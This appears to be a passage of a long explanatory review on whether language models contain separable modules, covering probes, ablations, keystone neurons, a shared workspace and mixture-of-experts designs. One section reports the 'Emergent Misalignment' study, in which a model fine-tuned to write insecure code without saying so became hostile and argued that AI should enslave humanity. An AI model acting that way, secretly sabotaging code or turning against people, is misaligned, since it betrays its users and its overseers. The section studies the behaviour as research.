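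Mixed neurons can also result from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart. This works well when only one feature is active at a time. But because the directions overlap, deleting one weakens the signal for each of the others by a quarter, and no linear map can separate three features into independent subspaces of a two-dimensional space. Superposition therefore limits how finely a network can be divided, though it may still have a few large, separate subspaces.

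### Two tasks in a small network

Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in at each time step, on 11 simple tasks. Each network had 256 units. In one task, the network has to respond in the opposite direction from a stimulus, and in another it has to report which of two stimuli is stronger.

The researchers removed each task's block and measured the damage with a double dissociation index:

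DDI = max(min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0)

S₁ and S₂ are the drops in accuracy on the task where each removal is meant to reduce it, and C₁ and C₂ are the drops on the task where the removal should leave it unchanged. In the imaginary network that finds and judges plans, the intended drops were 51 and 34 points and the unintended drops were both 3 points, so the index would be 0.34 − 0.03 = 0.31.

| Way of dividing the network | Softplus units | Tanh units |
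|---|---|---|
| By neuron | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The two kinds of network differ only in the function that turns a unit's input into its activation. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU and never goes below zero, while tanh gives values between −1 and 1. In the softplus networks, 74% of units varied mainly with one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in the tanh networks. Earlier researchers had seen this mixing of tasks within units and concluded that tanh networks lacked modules. The table suggests that tanh networks do have modules, but that these modules are not made of separate units.

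Every rotation is also a linear map, so the best linear map must separate the tasks at least as well as the best rotation. For softplus, the linear map scored 0.70 and the rotation 0.73, probably because the program didn't find the best linear map. A low index is therefore weaker evidence than a high one.

The difference between softplus and tanh may come from how units switch off. A softplus unit that is off stays near zero when its input changes slightly, so the network can easily leave it out of a task, whereas a tanh unit is most sensitive to its input when its activation is near zero. If this is the reason, specialisation should vary between parts of a transformer. Han and colleagues found specialised neurons in the feed-forward layers, which use ReLU or a similar activation function. The residual stream has no activation function acting on each number, so training should be less likely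 to dedicate separate numbers to each task.

### Syntax and meaning in language models

Saha and colleagues also looked for separate subspaces for grammatical structure and meaning in GPT-2 XL and two smaller language models. They trained the map on 3,900 sentences, each with a paraphrase and a sentence that had the same structure but different words. For example, "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" has the same structure as "Dolphins navigate through echoes in their brains when hunting". The training pulled paraphrases together in one subspace and structural matches together in the other.

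They tested the map on 627 new sentences. For each one, a program looked for the nearest sentence in each subspace. In one test it had to find a single structural match among 70 paraphrases, and in the other a single paraphrase among 70 structural matches. The table shows the wrong subspace's success rate in GPT-2 XL as a share of the right subspace's rate.

| Way of dividing the activity | Meaning subspace finds the structural match | Syntax subspace finds the paraphrase |
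|---|---|---|
| By neuron | 100% | 100% |
| After a rotation | 15% | 52% |
| After a general linear map | 5% | 21% |

In retrieval tests, the linear map separated structure from meaning quite well, while sorting the neurons into groups didn't separate them at all. The paper's abstract describes syntax and meaning as dissociating under ablation, but the researchers didn't test what the model could still do after either subspace was removed. They mention such behavioural tests as a natural next step. A convincing result would be a model that wrote sensible but ungrammatical sentences without its syntax subspace, and grammatical nonsense without its meaning subspace.

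In another experiment, they trained ten recurrent networks to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. One direction in the networks' activity accounted for 77% of the variation in the motion signal, but removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing a larger subspace, found by training a linear map, cut accuracy on motion from 87% to 51%, about chance, and left accuracy on colour at 84%. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers should be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network.

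The syntax subspace may also capture something simpler than syntax. The whale and dolphin sentences share "through", "their" and "when" in the same positions. The researchers averaged the activity over all the words in a sentence, so a subspace that mostly encoded these function words could account for many of the structural matches.

### Would a flexible search find modules anywhere?

GPT-2 XL's running vector has 1,600 numbers, so a general linear map on it has about 2.6 million adjustable values. With that much freedom, the program might be creating the division it reports. The linear level is also permissive in principle, because slanted axes can separate two functions that each read a single direction, as long as the directions aren't parallel.

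To check this, Saha and colleagues compared the trained maps in the motion and colour networks with two controls. The trained maps had an average index of 0.26, compared with 0.001 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled answers. They also tested the program on pairs of tasks that share their main computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them, and it failed. Even with the most favourable settings, the index was no higher than about 0.05.

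Image models showed a similar contrast when researchers tried to separate a picture's content from its artistic style. In Swin-Base, a picture's nearest neighbours in the style subspace shared its style 16 times as often as its neighbours in the content subspace did. With shuffled labels, neighbours in the two subspaces shared its style about equally often. The same was true in ResNet-18, an older image model, even with the correct labels. So a flexible search doesn't find modules in every network.

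The researchers ran these controls on recurrent networks and image models, so the results don't fully settle the matter for language models. Testing on new sentences does show that the language map hadn't just memorised its training examples. But shuffled labels are an easy control to pass, because they leave the program with nothing real to find. A harder control would use two real but arbitrary properties, such as a sentence's length and whether it mentions an animal. If those separated as cleanly as syntax and meaning, the result would show only that the model records different facts in different directions.

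### Searching without naming the functions first

The researchers in these experiments chose which functions to look for. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a program to find groups of neurons without choosing their functions first. They gave a varied set of instructions to three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, and recorded how active each neuron was on each instruction. The program matched each group of neurons with a group of instructions on which those neurons were especially active. It moved each neuron to the group that most improved the overall score, did the same for each instruction, and repeated both steps until nothing moved.

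The researchers used a language model to help name the groups. When they asked for ten groups in the 3-billion-weight model, one was for algorithmic programming and another for writing. With 20, the writing group split into creative, formal and professional writing. The programming, mathematics and science groups had similar patterns of activity, which fits Han and colleagues' decision to treat code and arithmetic as one domain.

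However, the program puts every neuron into exactly one group and returns as many groups as the researchers request. Its score multiplies the average activity within the groups by a measure of balance:

B = K / Σ 1/(NₖMₖ)

Here K is the number of groups, and group k has Nₖ neurons and Mₖ instructions. Dividing 100 neurons and 20 instructions evenly between two groups gives a balance of 500, but if one group has only one neuron and one instruction, the balance is about 2. The program therefore strongly favours groups of similar size and would return such groups even for a network with no natural divisions.

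The groups contain useful information. In the largest model, the average activity of ten groups was enough to predict an instruction's category 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the best standard clustering method. But Yu and colleagues grouped neurons that tend to be active together, and their main experiments don't test the effect of disabling them. Their map can suggest functions that nobody thought to look for, but it doesn't show that disabling the writing neurons would make the model worse at writing.

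### Keystone neurons

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for neurons that every task needs. They gave each model a general-knowledge question, a mathematics problem, a programming task and a word problem in Chinese, and kept the neurons that were among the most active on all four. They then switched off the highest-ranked of these in increasing numbers until the model broke down. They call these keystone neurons.

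The base version of Llama-3.1-8B has 1,245,184 neurons, counting parts of the attention heads, and only 30 of them were keystone neurons. The instruction-tuned version has 90 keystone neurons. The table shows its scores after different changes to 90 neurons.

| Neurons changed | General knowledge | Mathematics | Multilingual mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 49.6% | 79.2% | 53.2% |
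| Random neurons, switched off | 70.6% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 54.5% |
| Neurons with large weights, switched off | 67.6% | 29.5% | 64.5% | 44.3% |
| Keystone neurons, switched off | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Keystone neurons, held at their average | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers had to switch off about 144,000 randomly chosen neurons to cause the same collapse. Across the models they studied, sets of keystone neurons found with different prompts overlapped by 74% to 97%.

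Each question on the general-knowledge test has four options, so a model guessing at random would score about 25%. The damaged model scored zero, probably because it had stopped writing answers that the marking program could read. The score is therefore poor evidence of how much knowledge was left.

Qwen3-8B gives another reason for caution. Without its 126 keystone neurons, it too scored zero on every test, but its perplexity on web text (roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between) rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. It could still predict ordinary text fairly well, so perhaps it had lost the ability to keep a long answer on track.

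Keystone neurons may therefore be like a computer's power supply, which every program needs but which doesn't do the programs' work. The comparison is imperfect, though. Holding the neurons at their average activity didn't help, so the network needs their exact values at each token. They are the opposite of a module, since removing them harms everything the network does.

Keystone neurons could exist alongside Han and colleagues' specialised neurons. Attribution patching finds neurons that respond differently to two versions of a problem, so it would probably miss many keystone neurons, which are strongly and steadily active on almost every input.

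### A shared workspace

Different functions can need the same neurons without exchanging any information. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports something closer to a shared store of information. The idea comes from a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes run in parallel, mostly unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a "global workspace" that all of them can access. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, looked for a similar shared store in language models and took no position on whether the models have experiences.

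They started from what a model is ready to say. Suppose a small change to the running vector in a middle layer makes the model more likely to say "spider" later. In a single prompt, this might be due to something peculiar to that prompt, so they averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final layer, token t′) / ∂h(middle layer, token t)

Here h is the running vector, and t′ is the same token as t or a later one. Combining J with the weights that convert the final vector into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. This method, called the Jacobian lens, produces a ranked list of words that a layer's activity makes the model more likely to say. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

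Only a few of these directions are strongly active at once, and the researchers call the set of patterns they can form the J-space. Because the vocabulary has more tokens than the vector has dimensions, the directions together may cover the whole space, so the J-space isn't the kind of subspace that Saha and colleagues look for. As in superposition, this works because most directions are inactive most of the time.

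Gurnee and colleagues then changed this activity, using one method that swaps two concepts. Suppose the question is how many legs a web-spinning animal has. The experimenter measures the activity along the directions for "spider" and "ant" and swaps the two values, leaving everything else unchanged. If later layers rely on this information, the answer should change from eight to six.

They also suppressed the J-space as a whole. The model could still write fluently, understand its input and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. In a third experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in conversations without any interruption, and removing the concepts this training had added to the J-space mostly reversed the improvement.

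Some of the evidence is less surprising than it sounds, because the lens selects directions for their average effect on later words, and such directions are bound to have some influence on later layers in many contexts. But suppressing them would then be expected to damage speech most, and fluent speech was among the abilities that survived. Complex reasoning may simply be easier to disrupt, so the results need to be compared with the effects of equally severe damage outside the J-space. The training experiment is harder to explain in these ways, because it linked particular concepts to a particular change in behaviour.

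The evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's work on its own models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small example on an open model. Two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory also gave Anthropic's work some scrutiny before publication. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers, during which Anthropic's report changed partly in response to their questions.

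The resemblance to the brain is only partial. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a language model has no obviously separate processors feeding the workspace, and that information passes through the layers once instead of circulating. The J-space also acts as a workspace only in some layers. In roughly the first third of the network, the lens gives mostly meaningless lists, and in the last few layers it mainly shows the next word.

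### Cutting a model into pieces

Specialised neurons and a shared workspace can coexist because a feed-forward neuron has two sets of weights. Its input weights determine when it is active, and its output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. One group of neurons might be active on 3 + 5 and another on a question about spiders' legs, while both add to the direction that represents "eight". A later layer could then output the number or double it, whichever group produced it, because both groups represent it in the same way.

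Researchers could test this by combining the methods. Switching off the arithmetic neurons should remove "eight" from the lens output when the model does sums, but not when it answers questions about spiders. Suppressing the direction for "eight" should disrupt both tasks.

If models work like this, removing an ability will be much easier than extracting it. In the motion and colour networks, removing everything outside the two specialised subspaces lowered accuracy on both tasks from 87% to about 72%. A network that judged only motion would therefore need the motion subspace and much of the rest. Similarly, a separate arithmetic model would need the arithmetic neurons, the keystone neurons, the layers that process the question and the layers that turn a result into words, so an engineer would have to copy most of the original language model to build it.

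Modules that appear only after a rotation are also awkward to cut out because each one can be spread over every neuron, so deleting a module may not let the engineer delete any neurons. In the residual stream, she can largely avoid this problem by building the rotation into the weights on either side and then dropping the unwanted dimensions. That doesn't work inside a feed-forward layer, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately and gives different results after a rotation.

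A shared workspace can also spread mistakes. If "ant" enters it in place of "spider", every later layer that uses the animal's identity will get the wrong animal. Even a separate signal for whether the answer is correct could mark "six legs" as correct if that signal depends on the same entry.

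## Is there a critic inside the network?

Researchers can often predict from a language model's activations whether its answer will be right. A few have also found components that a model needs to check its work. Neither finding shows that the model contains a critic, because the activations may reflect something simpler than a judgement, and the components may also help produce the answer.

### Reading correctness from the activations

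The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations while leaving the network itself unchanged. As Barez and colleagues recount, probes became popular in the late 2010s, when researchers used them to look for things like syntactic categories and sentence length. The simplest kind calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the network's running vector at some layer, w and b are learned, and σ turns any number into a probability. If h is (5, 3), w is (1, −1) and b is −1, the sum is 1 and the probability is 73%.

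Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, probed six reasoning models, five of them trained on R1's answers. They split each chain of reasoning at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and used another language model to check the answer in each piece against the correct one. They then trained a probe to predict the result of that check from the last layer's activity at the end of the piece.

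For an 8-billion-weight Llama model on the MATH problems, the probe had an AUC of 0.84. This is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its accuracy was 79%, only slightly better than approving every answer, because about 77% of the answers were right.

The probe was still useful for deciding when to stop reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the reasoning at the first answer the probe rated at least 85% likely to be right, the model used 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. A 90% threshold saved 19% of the tokens without reducing accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% when the probe was used to stop at a similar number of tokens.

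Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models encode whether an answer is correct but fail to use that information. This may be a little too harsh, because the probe was trained on labelled answers to recognise which activity accompanies correct ones, and the models had no such labels while reasoning. Most of the models had also learned to imitate reasoning chains from R1, whose training did not reward stopping early.

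The signal wasn't very general either. A probe trained on school mathematics had an AUC of 0.80 on the MATH problems but only 0.56 on logic puzzles, where a probe trained on the puzzles reached 0.67.

### What else could a probe be reading?

A probe can succeed even if the network hasn't evaluated its own answer. Networks get hard questions wrong more often, so a probe that detects how hard a question looks will predict mistakes. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares probes with predictions based on the prompt alone, including the question's category. Using the activations improved accuracy by at most about three percentage points, which was within the noise.

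*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that run the same layers several times. Features of the question and the model's token probabilities predicted whether an answer was right with an AUC of 0.68, and adding the activations raised this by only about 0.05. But the activations seemed to contain information about more than the question's difficulty. In 73 pairs of answers drawn from 43 questions, adding them raised the rate of picking the right answer from 52% to 69%.

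An answer's visible features can also predict whether it is correct. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had small models write conclusions to logical arguments. For a model with 4 billion weights, ten visible features such as length and format predicted correctness with an AUC of about 0.95, versus 0.82 for a probe on the activations. The wrong answers were often just fragments.

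They then removed this clue by having the model answer only yes or no. They gave Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, and it answered yes every time. Yet a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, even for types of argument it hadn't been trained on. Part of that score came from how plausible the conclusions sounded, since a probe still reached 0.82 when the model wasn't given the premises.

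The obvious reading is that the model knew the answer and hid it, but most of the information had in fact reached the output. The model answers yes if

m = score(yes) − score(no)

is above zero. It was always above zero, but it tended to be higher for valid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.89. Moving the cut-off from 0 to about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In the 4-billion-weight version, the probe was hardly better than m. A badly placed cut-off may also be part of the reason why asking DiVR's generator for a yes or no was useless when a small trained head on the same network worked.

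A signal that doesn't reflect difficulty or appearance may still not track the truth. A model usually judges its right answers to be correct, so a probe trained on correctness could be detecting the model's own judgement instead. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) found that conventional probes often ranked wrong answers that the model judged correct above right answers that it judged wrong. In all four models tested, the direction for the model's judgement carried over between mathematics and factual recall, but the direction for actual correctness did not.

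This is a problem for using a probe to detect lies or mark exams. It is less of a problem for an internal critic, because a critic's judgement can be wrong. But such a critic would rate the model's confident mistakes as correct, so reading its output directly would not remove the shared blind spots that make self-checking unreliable.

### Disabling the check in a number puzzle

A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. To test that, researchers have to interfere with the network's activity, as Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) did in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on the Countdown puzzle, using R1-Zero's method, until its chains of thought all had the same form. To make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, the model tries one combination after another, writing "(not 28)" after each failure and "(this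 works)" after 40 × 14 / 20.

Because the verdict always comes in the same place, Lee and colleagues could examine the activity just before it. A probe predicted the verdict with over 90% accuracy at most layers. They used the probe to find feed-forward neurons whose output pushes the model towards words like "success" or "failed". Switching off the success neurons made the model less certain, but "this" usually remained its most likely next word.

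Attention mattered more. When the model reached a correct solution, 33 of its 576 attention heads put at least 10% of their attention on the target number in the prompt. Switching off all 33, or just three of them in layer 17, almost always stopped the model from recognising a correct solution. The model wrote that the solution was wrong and kept trying, and most of the neurons for success became nearly inactive. The heads apparently detect that the result matches the target, and the feed-forward neurons help turn this into a verdict.

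The check probably only compares two numbers. In the example Lee and colleagues print, the model calculates 40 − 14 − 20 as −10 instead of 6, then correctly writes that this isn't 28. If a wrong sum came to 28, this kind of check would approve it.

The experiment has two gaps. The model had originally solved all 300 test problems and recognised that it had, so a model that rejected every attempt would produce the same result. The researchers also switched the heads off only after the model had written its attempts, just before it gave a verdict, so the experiment can't show whether the heads also matter for generating attempts.

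Findings from a small model trained on one puzzle also may not hold for a general-purpose model. In Countdown, the model is given a target number to check its answer against, but there is no such number when checking a proof or a diagnosis. Lee and colleagues expect checks without a known target to use similar subspaces, but they didn't test this.

The researchers also tested Countdown on a general reasoning model with 14 billion weights that had learned from R1. To disrupt its checking, they had to switch off 351 of its 1,920 heads (18%), compared with three of 576 in the puzzle-trained model. Even then, the model usually marked the correct solution as wrong, wrote "Wait", and corrected itself. Training on one task can therefore concentrate a check in a few components, but a general model seems to have several ways to make the same check. Before its puzzle training, the 3-billion-weight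 model was in between: the 33 heads were still important, but the three had less effect.

### A check that runs before the sum is finished

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing the two roles, because the researchers looked for the parts that do a sum as well as the parts that check it. They gave four small models short word problems with solutions and had them label each solution valid or invalid. For example, a solution might state that 5 + 8 = 16 and then conclude that Jane has 13 apples.

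The models relied on attention heads that respond when the digits of two numbers match, which the researchers call consistency heads. This catches an error if the solution contradicts itself. But if the solution states that 5 + 8 = 16 and concludes that Jane has 16 apples, the numbers match and this check misses the error. Qwen-2.5-1.5B correctly labelled both the flawed solution and its correct counterpart only 12% of the time, though it could work out 5 + 8. Replacing the activity of six consistency heads with their activity on a contradictory solution made it detect many more of these errors.

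The check fails partly because it takes place in the middle layers, before the correct sum becomes available in higher ones. When Bertolazzi and colleagues added the activity from layer 22 back in at layer 1, the model's accuracy on these problems rose by about 81 percentage points.

Writing the answer down may have much the same effect. Once a model has written "13", the number re-enters the network at the first layer, and the consistency heads can compare it with the 16 in the solution. This might explain why the judge in Zhou's experiment accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer first. If so, a reasoning model is a better critic partly because of the text it writes, and a search of its neurons alone would miss this.

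### Neurons that track expected reward

PPO trains a separate value network to predict whether an answer will succeed. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for something similar inside the language model. They trained a probe to estimate the chance that the model would get a problem right, then removed the inputs the probe weighted least. With fewer than 1% of the inputs left, the probe predicted about as well as before. They call the remaining inputs value neurons, although each is a single number in the running vector, not a feed-forward neuron.

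They also looked for "dopamine neurons", named after brain cells that signal the difference between expected and actual reward. Here the signal is the change in the chance of success from one paragraph to the next:

δₜ = γVₜ − Vₜ₋₁

PPO credits each step in the same way when λ = 0, so a mistake gives a negative signal and a correction gives a positive one. To measure the chance of a correct answer at each point, Xu and colleagues had the model finish the answer several times. They then used a probe on these neurons to choose the best of four candidate paragraphs as the model wrote. Three models averaged 72.3% on MATH500 with this method, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random and 67.3% for asking the model how likely each candidate was to be right. They used the layer where the probe worked best, which may slightly inflate the result.

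The ablations had large effects. The table shows the MATH500 scores of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model after the researchers set 1% of the neurons in one layer to zero. The model normally scores 75.2%.

| Layer | Value neurons set to zero | Random neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |

In layer 2, the same ablation cut the score on school mathematics from 93.0% to 52.8%, while scores on two tests of factual recall changed by less than four points. Xu and colleagues suggest that the neurons are specific to reward.

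But one should be able to remove a critic without ruining the actor. An engineer can discard PPO's value network after training, and the language model will solve problems just as well. Removing the value neurons severely damages the model's problem-solving, so either its reasoning depends on a running estimate of success or these neurons do some other job. Testing the model on factual questions would not rule out general damage to long chains of reasoning, because such questions need only a short answer. Removing Qwen3-8B's keystone neurons may have caused similar damage.

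Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the value neurons may overlap with the few positions in the running vector that have very large values, and they describe the ablations as preliminary, although their abstract calls them causal evidence. One control does support them. They trained a similar probe to predict the next token and set its top neurons to zero, which had no effect, so this procedure doesn't always select fragile neurons. (It also shows again that a probe can read information from neurons that the network doesn't need.)

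The value neurons may also be tracking the difficulty of the question. Before the model had written anything, they predicted its success with an average AUC of 0.67, but question length alone gave 0.62. For the smallest model, length was the better predictor on both tests. No replication, successful or failed, seems to have been published yet.

### Has anyone separated checking from generating?

No published study seems to have shown a double dissociation between checking and generating. Each ablation so far provides data for only half of the comparison.

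| Parts changed | Effect on checking | Effect on generating answers |
|---|---|---|
| Three attention heads (Lee and colleagues) | Correct solutions rejected | Not tested |
| Six consistency heads (Bertolazzi and colleagues) | More errors detected | Not reported |
| Value neurons (Xu and colleagues) | Not measured directly | Severe damage |

A transformer can pass this test. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reports that Llama-2-7b does so for two ways of copying text. Without one set of attention heads, the model can't copy nonsense but can still translate words and find synonyms. Without another set, it can copy word for word but has trouble with translation and synonyms. Both sets do the generator's job, though, and neither is a critic.

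*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) comes closest to the right comparison. It describes ablating one attention head or layer at a time and measuring the damage to both comprehension and production. However, understanding a text isn't the same as judging it. The paper also withdraws two of its own statistics, because one depended on an arbitrary choice of scale and the other reflected a term that both scores shared.

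Countdown would be a good task for the full test. An experimenter could switch off Lee and colleagues' three heads for the whole chain and have a program count how many of the model's first ten attempts reach the target. To test checking, she could give the model attempts from another source, half of them correct, so that rejecting everything would score only 50%. She would then look for other components whose removal makes the model's own attempts worse but doesn't change its verdicts on the supplied ones.

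The three heads might well pass their half of the test, because the model in the printed example seems to work through the combinations in a fixed order and may not need the target until it checks. A better player would use the target to choose which combinations to try, so the same heads could matter for both choosing and checking.

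## Models built with separate modules

When one network does every job, retraining it for one of them can change how it does the others. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) described an extreme case in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant writes code with security holes without mentioning them. They then asked the model selected open-ended questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, and some argued that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

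When the user in the training examples wanted insecure code for a computer security class, the fine-tuned model stayed well behaved, so insecure code alone didn't cause the misbehaviour. The model seems to have learned more about the kind of assistant that would secretly sabotage code than about code itself.

Researchers at OpenAI found evidence for this explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Using sparse autoencoders, they identified a pattern of activity that was associated with villainous characters and grew stronger during the harmful fine-tuning. When they strengthened the pattern in a normal model, it misbehaved, and when they suppressed it in the misaligned model, that model behaved better. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples also largely reversed the misalignment.

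If a model uses the same representation of the assistant's character for every kind of task, a narrow change to that representation can alter its behaviour in all of them. This sharing is also useful, because what the model learns from good examples in one task can improve its behaviour in others. Engineers who build a model from separate modules hope to confine a change to one module, but they may lose some of this benefit.

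### One token in a mixture of experts

The most common built-in division is the mixture of experts. Each block has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has hundreds of experts per layer, and DeepSeek trained R1 from its base version.

The router turns a token's vector x into one score per expert, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The layer's output is

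output = Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the k experts with the highest pᵢ

Here Eᵢ(x) is what expert i produces from the vector. Some designs add a shared expert that runs on every token.

Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two per token. For the word "bond" in an article about chemistry, the router gives them these scores:

| Expert | Score | Probability | Runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 64% | Yes |
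| B | 1 | 24% | Yes |
| C | 0 | 9% | No |
| D | −1 | 3% | No |

The layer adds 0.64 times A's output to 0.24 times B's and does not use C or D. The next block repeats the process with its own router and experts.

Engineers usually divide a model into experts to reduce computation. A model with 14 billion weights may use only about 1 billion for each token, so it needs much less computation than an ordinary model of the same size. It needs just as much memory, though, because the next token might use any expert.

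A router could also send everything to one favourite expert. To prevent this, training adds a penalty for uneven use:

L = n Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is that expert's average probability. If a router picked one of four experts per token and used them all equally, L would be 1. If it always picked the same one with certainty, L would be 4. The penalty doesn't depend on what the experts know, only on how busy they are.

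### What the experts specialise in

Experts in standard mixture-of-experts models mostly specialise in surface features of the text, rather than in subjects such as law or biology. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) grouped tokens from 12,000 documents by which experts the router favoured. In a standard model, the groups had labels such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, and processing a single document used experts from many groups.

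Other researchers doubt even this much specialisation. Wang and colleagues cite one study that finds it in only a tiny subset of experts, and another, *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026), that attributes much of the apparent specialisation to the geometry of the vectors.

The penalty for uneven use may partly explain why routers sort text by grammar rather than by subject. Engineers often calculate this penalty over a few documents at a time, so a router that sent a whole medical article to a few medical experts would incur a large one. Sorting by grammar avoids this, because nearly every document contains prepositions and names.

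Wang and colleagues' model, EMO, has 128 experts per layer and runs eight per token. During training, the router averages its probabilities over a whole document and uses the result to pick a pool of experts. It must then choose every token's experts from that pool. If the pool for the chemistry article contained B, C and D but not A, the router would have to send the word "bond" to B and C, with weights of 67% and 24%. No one labels the documents by subject, so the method relies on most documents sticking to one subject.

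To make this work, Wang and colleagues calculated the penalty over many more documents, so that different documents could use different experts without leaving any idle. They also varied the size of the pool at random, because a model trained with one size did badly with any other.

EMO's groups had labels such as health, news reporting, and US politics and elections. The researchers then kept only the experts most relevant to a subject and deleted the rest. They tested the smaller model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects, and on a harder version called MMLU-Pro.

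| Experts kept | Accuracy lost by EMO | Accuracy lost by a standard mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | About 1 point | About 10 points |
| 12.5% | About 3 points | About 15 points |

The standard mixture scored 42.4% on MMLU with all its experts, so a loss of 15 points leaves it only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. EMO's subsets also matched or beat models of the same size trained from scratch. A handful of example questions was enough to choose the right experts.

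Wang and colleagues say that the complete EMO model matches a standard mixture, but it did so only on MMLU, with 42.8%, and scored lower in the other four comparisons. The biggest gaps were on GSM8K, where EMO solved 12.0% of the problems and the standard mixture solved 13.9%, and on five tests with written answers, where EMO averaged 57.9 and the standard mixture 59.7. These gaps are small, but both models are weak, so it is unclear whether the gaps would stay small in a model that could do advanced mathematics.

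The experiment also shows only that the selected experts are sufficient, not that they are necessary. Wang and colleagues suggest that a service for children could switch off the experts for gambling or adult content, but this would achieve little if the remaining experts contain enough information about those subjects. A subset of experts isn't a complete module either, because it still needs the attention layers and the shared expert that every subject uses.

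### Four experts modelled on the brain

EMO finds its own subjects. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, chose theirs in advance, based on four networks in the human brain. Several of them had previously searched ordinary language models for a language network. Their design, MiCRo, has these experts:

| Expert | Brain network it imitates | Job |
|---|---|---|
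| Language | Language network | Words and grammar |
| Logic | Multiple demand network | Mathematics and other demanding problems |
| Social | Theory of mind network | Other people's beliefs and intentions |
| World | Default mode network | Memory, events and longer stories |

AlKhamissi and colleagues started with small pretrained models, including versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion weights. They made four copies of every block, including its attention heads, and added a router that sends each token to one copy in each layer. The copies begin with identical weights, so any differences between them must come from training.

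Training has three stages. For the first, OpenAI's o1 wrote step-by-step answers to problems from 19 datasets, and GPT-4o labelled each sentence with one of the four experts, which produced 3,055 examples. In an answer about dividing a restaurant bill, for example, a sentence about the total might go to the logic expert and one about a friend's embarrassment to the social expert. Each expert learned to predict the tokens in the sentences assigned to it.

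In the second stage, the researchers froze the experts and trained only the routers on the same examples, so that the routers could choose an expert without a label. In the third, they trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples of instructions and responses, about 300 times as many as in the earlier stages. These examples had no labels, yet the division largely survived. A likely reason is that it reinforces itself. Once one expert is slightly better at mathematics, the router sends it more mathematics, and the extra training improves it further.

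The routers' choices also agree fairly well with people's judgements. On 1,000 short sentences, the probability of choosing the social expert correlated at 0.7 with human ratings of how much each sentence was about someone's mental state.

Removing the logic expert greatly lowered scores on two sets of mathematics problems, while removing the social expert slightly improved them. This is good evidence that the two experts do different things. In broader tests, some groups of questions depended mainly on one expert, but others, especially in the BIG-Bench Hard reasoning tasks, depended on several.

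Removing the language expert harmed performance on every test, which makes it a poor module by the usual definition. This is unsurprising, because the early layers send most tokens to this expert, so the other experts receive badly processed input without it. Han and colleagues altered language neurons with little harm to other tasks, probably because they did so only after the model had read the question.

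AlKhamissi and colleagues also applied the tests that neuroscientists use to locate brain networks. The test for demanding thought picked out the logic expert, as intended. The language test picked out the language expert in early layers but the world expert in later ones. The test for understanding other minds didn't clearly pick out the social expert, but it has only ten pairs of stories, which may be too few for a reliable result.

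### Did the division cost MiCRo anything?

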